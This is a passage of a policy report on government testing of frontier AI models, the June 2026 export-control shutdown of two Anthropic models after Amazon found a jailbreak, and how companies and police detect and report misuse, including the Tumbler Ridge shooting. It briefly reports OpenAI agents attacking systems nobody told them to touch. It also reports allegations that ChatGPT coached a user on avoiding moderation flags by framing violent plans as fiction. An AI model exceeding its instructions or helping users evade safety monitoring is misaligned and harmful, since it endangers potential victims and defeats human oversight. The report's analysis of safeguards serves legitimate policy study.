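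The British institute, AISI, has no more power than CAISI to demand a model. Reports emerged in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. AISI disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He didn't name the other models, and he acknowledged that a country relying on foreign technology can't be sure of keeping its access.

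| | NSA, under the order | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Defense Department | Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| How it gets unreleased models | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary agreements |
| Dangers covered | Cyber | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber and others |
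| Publishes results | No | Not since June 2026 | Yes |
| Can block a release | No | No | No |
| Annual budget | Secret | $10 million | About six to eight times CAISI's |

The budget figures are rough, but press estimates imply that UK AISI has between $60 million and $80 million a year. Even $60 million would make a big difference to CAISI. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 of them and leave nothing for computing. The NSA's total budget is a poor guide to how well it can test a model. Press reports based on unnamed sources put its spending in the billions of dollars, but most of that presumably pays for intercepting communications around the world, and nobody has published what the agency spends on testing AI.

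### What secret knowledge adds

Secret knowledge is most useful for choosing what to test and for interpreting the results. A civilian tester can discover that a model breaks into a certain type of firewall. An intelligence officer may know whether a foreign hacking unit has been stuck at that firewall for two years, which would make the discovery urgent, or got past it long ago, in which case the model adds little to what the unit can already do.

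Secrets help much less with running the tests. Testers have to give the model suitable tools, allow it enough attempts and notice when it succeeds by a trick that wouldn't work on a real network. People learn this by working with many models, and CAISI and UK AISI have publicly done more of that than any intelligence agency. The NSA may have done as much in secret, but outsiders can't check.

A published result can also reach people with no clearance who need to act on it. A hospital's security manager can use AISI's findings to ask for a bigger repair budget, but she can't use a classified score unless somebody is allowed to tell her about it. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the Astra model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and explained that threshold. A model at that level can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems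 without a person guiding each step. The NSA's threshold could be higher or lower, and only people with access to it know which.

An agency could supply secret tasks without taking charge of testing, and CAISI's agreements already allow this. The Federation of American Scientists proposes another arrangement, in which research centres with long-term government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the assessments independently and federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

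Intelligence officers may reasonably object that each additional person who knows about an undisclosed flaw makes a leak more likely. For the most sensitive tasks, the NSA might have to run the test itself and pass on only the score. That would justify a small secret test inside the agency, alongside a larger civilian programme. The NSA's director still wouldn't have to decide which models count as dangerous, because another official could weigh the secret score with the rest of the evidence.

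### What a cyber-only threshold leaves out

The order's threshold does not cover biology. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) praised the order for beginning to build institutions that will be needed as AI advances. Officials could add a biological threshold later, but the NSA would be a poor choice to set it because the agency specialises in communications and computer networks. A biological test requires people who have grown viruses and know which steps usually go wrong.

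Starting with cyber tests was understandable, because Mythos had just alarmed the government and testers can run a complete cyber attack and see whether it worked. Testing whether a model helps a novice make a virus would require putting novices in a laboratory, as Hong and colleagues did. Such a trial would be very hard to fit into 30 days, so testers of a new model have to rely on written questions and expert judgement, which are less direct evidence.

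The case for secret tests is stronger in biology than in cyber operations. If a cyber test leaks, defenders can usually repair the flaws it exposed, at least in software that gets regular updates. If a leaked biology test reveals the one step that has defeated previous weapon makers, no similar repair is possible for the human body. Intelligence about foreign weapons programmes would also help testers ask better questions. The order provides classified tests for cyber operations, where publication is often useful to defenders, but no tests at all for biology, where secrecy matters most.

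A cyber benchmark measures how well a model can hack, not whether it stays within its instructions. Two equally skilled models would get the same score even if one regularly attacked computers nobody had told it to touch. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous because they were both skilled and disobedient, and testers have to check for disobedience separately.

CAISI can fill part of the gap, since it tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. But if a developer hasn't signed one and its model is good at biology but mediocre at hacking, the developer can comply with the order without any government biologist examining the model.

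## How a security order took two models off the market

None of the government bodies that test models can block a release, but in June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

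The government knew that Fable 5 was coming. American officials and UK AISI had helped test its safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that nobody objected.

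### From the warning to the shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) bases this account on unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, who also said Jassy was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's. Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied the call. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

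The White House ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof", an official told Politico (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). At about 1 p.m. on Friday, by Anthropic's account, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to News Times (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

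### How an export rule reached users inside the United States

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, American export law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under this rule, an engineering firm that gives controlled designs to a French employee in Texas has exported them to France.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg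 Traurig calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

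Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the order covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian visiting Chicago, but not Americans abroad. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people also reach its models through other companies' software, so Anthropic may not know who they are. It could either cut off all users or risk prosecution each time a foreigner used one of the models.

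It is doubtful that typing a question to a model involves an export. The user receives an answer, but the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

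The government has two possible replies. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, such as those containing information needed for a cyberattack. Commerce could also argue that access to a model lets a rival copy its abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds neither convincing. Lutnick's letter controlled the models rather than particular answers, and under the bureau's own rules, merely potential access to a technology does not release it.

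Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible on its face, but he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter. The lawyers who had read it were more sceptical. Mayer Brown accepts that there was some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using those grounds to restrict every foreigner. Concern about Chinese and Russian spies does little to explain why Canadians, for example, needed a licence.

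### Notice, reasons and appeal

Anthropic got the letter about four hours after the first call and received no written explanation of the danger. To put the models back on the market, it could apply for a licence from the department that had just imposed the requirement, negotiate with the same officials, or go to court.

The company chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may have little left to decide and the legal question may stay open.

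Two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other companies' models could do the same things, what would persuade him to restore access, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that export law requires before it controls an emerging technology.

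Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said at a hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. One department can therefore decide alone that a company needs a licence.

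Kessler denied that the decision "was based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who in his department makes such evaluations, he pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone consulted it before the order or what it advised.

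### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI czar but still advised the administration, gave its version the next day. Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call.

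These versions are easier to reconcile than they sound. Both sides agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the model when officials asked. A company may think it reasonable to see the evidence before recalling a product, while officials who believe they have found an emergency will probably treat the delay as a refusal.

The technical disagreement is harder to resolve. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had yielded a few minor, already known software flaws and one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. After two weeks of testing, the company reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed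 "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. The comparison doesn't prove that the technique would have failed on harder tasks, where Mythos-class models are better than the alternatives. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those stronger abilities. Officials told Fox Business it exposed all of them, and they have published no evidence for this.

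The order may have had a second reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain how it got in. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

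The administration had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

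If these suspicions were sound, they would fit the order's legal grounds better than the jailbreak does, since Lutnick had cited the risk from foreign military intelligence. Officials might also have been unable to explain them in public, but they could have explained them to Anthropic in private, and Anthropic says they didn't.

The NSA had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A civilian department made the decision, but an intelligence agency had argued for it and checked the evidence. Although the security agency was not strictly in the lead, the case shows how much such an agency can achieve through another department's legal powers.

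### The settlement

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

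His stated condition was that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic listed its side in more detail:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, before a broad release.
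- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with officials and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests, which then go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The fix therefore makes the service worse for honest users, although Anthropic says the problem it addresses was not dangerous.

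Most of these promises extend what Anthropic was already doing. It had given the government access to unreleased models for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell what the 18 days achieved. Neither side has said which change persuaded Lutnick. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to score jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. If officials and Anthropic had shared such a scale on 12 June, they could at least have argued using the same criteria.

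### The effect on allied nationals

If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American extremist could have gone on using Fable 5 after a British engineer was cut off. Governments and companies in allied countries were already using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. Some were still waiting for access after 26 June, because the first exemption covered only American organisations.

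Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling", since the same administration had loosened controls on advanced chip sales to China. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country which depends on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight". Both comments appear in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagrees with the French reading. He argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate security measure or a disproportionate one, but was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe.

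He is probably right about the motive, since the order also cut off Americans, but allies had reason to worry either way. The Congressional Research Service found that the shutdown had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI, according to MeriTalk. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, has seen this happen with satellites, encryption and night vision equipment. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that strict controls encourage customers to develop or buy alternatives, though he also thinks loose controls let dangerous technology reach China and Russia.

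### Justified caution or political leverage

The case for the order starts with Anthropic's own warnings about how well Mythos could hack. On 12 June officials had a warning from a credible company and no quick way to know how far the jailbreak went. If the jailbreak was serious, each day of delay would have given attackers more time to use it, while a short interruption would mostly cost money. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

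This is a good argument for stopping the model over a weekend, but a much weaker one for the two weeks that followed. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and somebody could have tried Amazon's examples on other models within a day or two. The interruption also harmed security, because defenders lost Mythos 5 as well.

Others saw the order as political leverage. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber capabilities. An administration official instead told Axios that this was because no other model had yet reached the level of Mythos. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also describes politics as a factor in the decision.

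Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and two facts support him. The published terms of the settlement don't mention that dispute, which was still in court a month later. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next release in the same month, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, although it received an order rather than a request. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the sale would take place under the risk of another shutdown. That risk gives officials leverage over the company, whether or not they intended it.

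Without published criteria, nobody can show which explanation is right. Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed any mandatory licence ten days earlier. Yet Lutnick said he had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and the official who spoke to Axios said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies which ignored the voluntary route now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal". The executive order does not specify what would trigger those tools. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the administration for choosing "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

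Anthropic objected that Lutnick's order followed no transparent statutory process and did not rest on technical facts, but it did not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for compulsory outside testing and for a government power to block models that the tests show to be unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such a law would suit Anthropic, which can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small competitor can. Outside testing also takes time, so the law would still need a short-term emergency power for a weekend like that one. Congress could require the official who uses it to give the developer written reasons, and have someone outside his department review them before he can extend the halt.

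## How misuse is detected, reported and disrupted

Withdrawing a model cuts off all its users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. AI companies more often close the accounts of the few who misuse it. But closing people's accounts only stops them from using that company's model, and they can carry on elsewhere unless someone identifies them, arrests them or warns their victims.

### From a flag to an arrest

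Suppose a man in Ohio claims to be a professional security tester and spends three weeks getting a chatbot to help him break into a hospital's network.

The AI company's staff are the first people who could notice someone misusing its AI. *Our commitment to community safety* describes OpenAI's procedure. Automated systems flag conversations that may break the company's rules, and staff then read them in context, because software can pick up worrying signals without capturing what the user intends. The reviewers can dismiss the flag or send it for closer examination. If they decide that the user should be banned, OpenAI tries to revoke their access immediately, close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal the ban.

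At this stage the company probably knows more about the attacker's plans than any agency does. It has everything he typed to the model, perhaps from before he broke any law. It knows much less about who he is. He may have given a false name, and if he is using a stolen API key, the account records identify the key's owner instead of him.

The company also can't see what he does elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* observes that attackers rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of their work. One company might see him polishing an email to the hospital's IT department while a competitor sees him asking how a common type of login server works, and neither would have a good reason to ban him.

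When a company detects a suspicious user, it has to decide whether to tell the authorities. The New York and Illinois laws will require large developers to report certain incidents, but suspicious behavior generally won't count as one, so the company mostly applies its own rules. If it bans the user without telling anyone, the police won't find out about him from the company, and he learns to be more careful.

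If the company does call the FBI, agents can compare his email address and payment details with complaints from other victims, informants' reports and intercepted messages. They may discover that he belongs to a known gang. With a court's permission, they can search his home, read his email and make other AI companies hand over his conversations. No company can do this, and a regulator usually can't either, because its powers cover the companies it supervises rather than their customers.

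Governments are asking AI companies for more data. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and its report on the second half of 2025. Content requests cover material such as conversations, and non-content requests cover other account records.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
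| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The total number of requests rose from 309 to 794 in six months. The requests can concern any crime, so the total doesn't measure misuse of AI. They help only when investigators already have a suspect and can guess which company the suspect used.

Finally, an agency acts on what it has learned. Police can arrest the man in Ohio. If he lives in Russia, American prosecutors can charge him and the Treasury can freeze his assets, but he may never stand trial. Agencies can still damage his operation. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used court orders to delete Chinese hackers' malware from hundreds of American routers, mostly in homes and small offices. A company that accessed those routers without the owners' permission would probably have committed a crime.

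Warning a victim, such as a hospital, may do more good than pursuing the hacker, because criminals using AI have taken over a victim's cloud systems within hours and hardly any criminal investigation moves that fast. If the hacker's conversations with the AI identify the victim, the AI company can warn it directly, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case. If they contain only an internet address, a government agency may be better at working out whose it is.

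If the man runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company sees his conversations with it. The case then starts with something he does outside the model, such as tripping an alarm on the hospital's network or boasting to a friend who calls the police. Security agencies' traditional methods are most valuable in such cases.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In a Canadian case, the process failed at the reporting stage when OpenAI closed a user's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Almost eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She killed her mother and a sibling at home, and six people at the local secondary school, five of them children.

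OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the shooter's account and did not tell the police at the time. The details of its internal discussion come from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. An automated system flagged her descriptions of gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Under OpenAI's rule, a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company decided that her conversations did not meet that standard. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after the shootings.

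Other organisations also had information about her. Castanet reports that she had built a simulation of a shopping mall massacre on the gaming platform Roblox, and that police had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. If OpenAI had reported her, officers might well have recognised the address, but no one can know whether they would have prevented the attack. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, the cybersecurity expert David Bruno (2026) warns against assuming that one report would certainly have stopped her.

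The ban may have made her harder to notice. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the police had named her. In September 2026 *Mother Jones* alleged that ChatGPT had told her, on this account, how to "never get flagged again" by presenting violent scenes as fiction and leaving out real places. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine also reported that she had discussed attacking a famous real mall on her first account. In November it reported that ChatGPT had advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). The province, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence, and no court has yet decided whether it was at fault.

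In late February Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had loosened its threshold for referring accounts to the police "several months ago". The threshold now covers users who pose a risk of imminent violence even if they don't discuss a target, means and timing. Under the new rule, she wrote, the company would refer the shooter's June 2025 account to the police. Global News reports in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that it asked exactly when the rule had changed and got no answer. If OpenAI changed the rule before the shooting, it could have applied it to accounts it had already banned, including the shooter's. It has since reviewed past cases, according to the office of Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister.

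The word "imminent" causes much of the difficulty. It fits a caller who says he is on his way to a school with a gun, but not a teenager who may spend months preparing, and even the loosened rule refers to imminent violence. I think the threshold for reporting should depend partly on how the police will respond. A mistaken report does limited harm if an officer phones somebody's parents, but an armed raid could get an innocent person killed. If a company could rely on the police to respond carefully at first, it could reasonably report weaker suspicions.

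OpenAI also promised to improve its detection of people who return after a ban and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Mental health and behavioural specialists now help it review difficult cases. Solomon complained at the time that he had seen no detailed plan, BetaKit reported in *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. By September, OpenAI was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute was reviewing the company's practices. Solomon's office still thought it was too early to call the changes sufficient.

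Canadian law has changed less than OpenAI's rules. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reports that the federal government's main proposal, Bill C-34, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and adopt protocols for conversations about suicide or violence. A new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the companies. Bruno describes a duty to interrupt certain crisis conversations and direct the user to human help, which is different from a duty to call the police. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reported that a House of Commons committee was still examining the bill around the start of December and that the minister responsible was open to amendments.

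British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants the Criminal Code changed so that AI companies are clearly accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that the law already applies to them. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agrees that Bill C-34 and existing offences would be enough.

A separate bill would require companies to keep more customer data and would make it easier for police and intelligence officers to get it, sometimes without a warrant. The House of Commons has approved it, but the Senate proposed amendments in late November, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). These powers would help officers who already have a suspect, but in June 2025 the police had no reason to ask OpenAI about Van Rootselaar.

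The case is further evidence that security agencies are not the only ones who can find dangerous people. OpenAI, a private company, noticed Van Rootselaar months before the attack but did not tell the police until afterwards. A supplier rule requiring OpenAI to report such cases could have got the information to people able to use it.

### What the United States has built

American officials spent much of 2026 reorganising their work on AI misuse. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA until 2 July to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. Under Section 2(d), the clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and get the most urgent ones repaired first. This work does not require identifying attackers. Once a hospital installs a repair,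 attackers can no longer use that flaw against it, even if they run their own AI models.

The administration named the project Gold Eagle and soon cut it back. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that by mid-August CISA was describing it as a layer that sorts reports and removes duplicates before passing them to an existing platform. Critics doubt that the platform's team can handle the number of flaws AI models now find, and worry that a single store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in 2027. The law that protects companies from liability when they share such information was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

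Section 4 of the order makes it a priority to prosecute hackers who use AI. It lists existing laws against identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. The section would not cover someone who used AI to grow a pathogen without hacking anything, though other criminal laws would.

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It tells them to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships with industry", in a passage about getting the best models to officials quickly, not about catching misuse. The memorandum is addressed to the FBI director, among others, but its public text doesn't assign the FBI to receive reports about suspicious users. A classified annex, due in early September, may go further.

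A later passage, more relevant to misuse, gave the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI technology. These may involve sharing threat intelligence, vetting employees and testing defences together. The main aim is to stop foreigners from stealing or copying models, but an agency could also use these partnerships to tell a company that a foreign hacking group had opened accounts with it.

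The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may make temporary exceptions, including for sharing threat intelligence. The threat intelligence exception is sensible because a company in dispute with the Pentagon may still be the first to see a foreign attack.

Attorney General Todd Blanche established the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. It includes representatives of the FBI, the National Security Division and other parts of the department. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the task force's six jobs from the memo, which include organising the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, preventing investigators from getting in each other's way, recommending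 priorities and dealing with Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. The task force will also write guidance on judging companies' compliance measures, which could give AI companies a reason to improve their monitoring before prosecutors examine it.

The task force has asked prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. This will probably slow cases down, according to National Law Review. The memo tells the task force to avoid delay, and prosecutors can skip the notice if someone is in immediate danger or evidence might be lost, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Coordination could help when an attacker uses several providers. If one office is investigating a stolen API key and another a hospital break-in, someone at headquarters might notice that both are looking for the same person.

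These arrangements help officials repair flaws, protect AI companies and organise cases that prosecutors already have. None of them publicly sets up a single place for an AI company to report a worrying user, or tells the company when to report one. A company can phone the FBI, but its staff largely decide whether to do so.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the break-ins by AI agents. Faegre Drinker explains that the bill would require companies to be able to shut down their models and suspend users who threaten a model's integrity, and to report any use of either power to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. That might be soon enough for studying patterns of misuse, but a victim usually needs a warning within hours. A company also wouldn't have to report a user it was still watching, because the duty starts only after it suspends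 a user or shuts down a model.

### Banks and amateur biologists

Banks have reported suspicious customers to the US government for decades. A bank that suspects money laundering must generally file a suspicious activity report within 30 days and must not tell the customer. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, which received about 4.6 million of them in the 2023 financial year. Congress protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file.

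It is hard to tell how many of these reports are useful. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions. In 2017, they reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed roughly 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank among those that kept track, 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held across all 19 institutions, investigators followed up on about 26,000 reports, or one for every 625 alerts.

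The banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and this measure doesn't count investigators who read a report without contacting the bank. In a 2020 study, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies. It estimated that 72% of those staff had used the banks' reports, including routine reports of large cash transactions, in their work from 2015 to 2018. A report that seems useless when it arrives can help investigators years later if the same name comes up in another case.

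A similar database might help with attackers who spread their work over several AI companies, because two weak reports about the same person could together provide strong evidence. But regulators can fine a bank for failing to report and rarely punish it for reporting too much, so banks file when in doubt. AI companies would probably do the same under a broad duty to report backed by fines. Bruno expects that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police and threaten privacy.

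OpenAI already reports child sexual abuse material and signs that a child is in danger to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit. It submitted 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. OpenAI says the centre reviews them and forwards them to law enforcement. Reporting on this scale is easier for abusive images because they are illegal whatever the sender intended, whereas someone who describes a school shooting may be a novelist, a frightened pupil or a future killer.

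The FBI took a more personal approach to amateur biologists, though relations started badly. In 2004, after the wife of Buffalo artist Steve Kurtz died of heart failure, terrorism investigators searched his home. Kurtz used harmless bacteria in his exhibitions. Prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. From about 2009 the bureau tried to win amateur biologists over. It sponsored a student competition in genetic engineering, and in 2012 it brought hobbyists from the United States and abroad to a meeting in California. It encouraged them to get to know the weapons of mass destruction coordinator in their local FBI office, as each of the 56 field offices has one.

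A hobbyist is more likely than an FBI agent who visits once a year to notice that a colleague is growing something dangerous, and he is more likely to mention it to an agent he has met than to a stranger. This depends on hobbyists working together. In a 2013 survey by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, only 8% of amateur biologists worked exclusively at home. There seems to be no public count of the tips the FBI received, and so few people have ever attempted a biological attack that the absence of one is weak evidence that the outreach worked.

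The FBI could get to know the few dozen companies that run the most capable models, though not the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. A company's reviewers could then describe a doubtful case to an officer they already knew, without naming the user, and ask whether it warranted a formal report. That kind of advice might have helped the dozen OpenAI employees who disagreed about Van Rootselaar.

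## Cooperation between countries' intelligence agencies

A hacker in Russia can use an American company's model, through an API key stolen from a Canadian business, to attack a hospital in France. The AI company has his conversations with the model, and the hospital has records of strange activity on its network. French police can investigate the break-in but can't search his home in Russia. A Dutch intelligence agency may have been reading his messages for months without knowing which hospital he meant. Any of them might be able to stop him if they shared this information.

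Real attacks also hit targets in several countries. By December 2026, separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. If the same people had carried out two of them, investigators would probably have had to share their findings to discover it.

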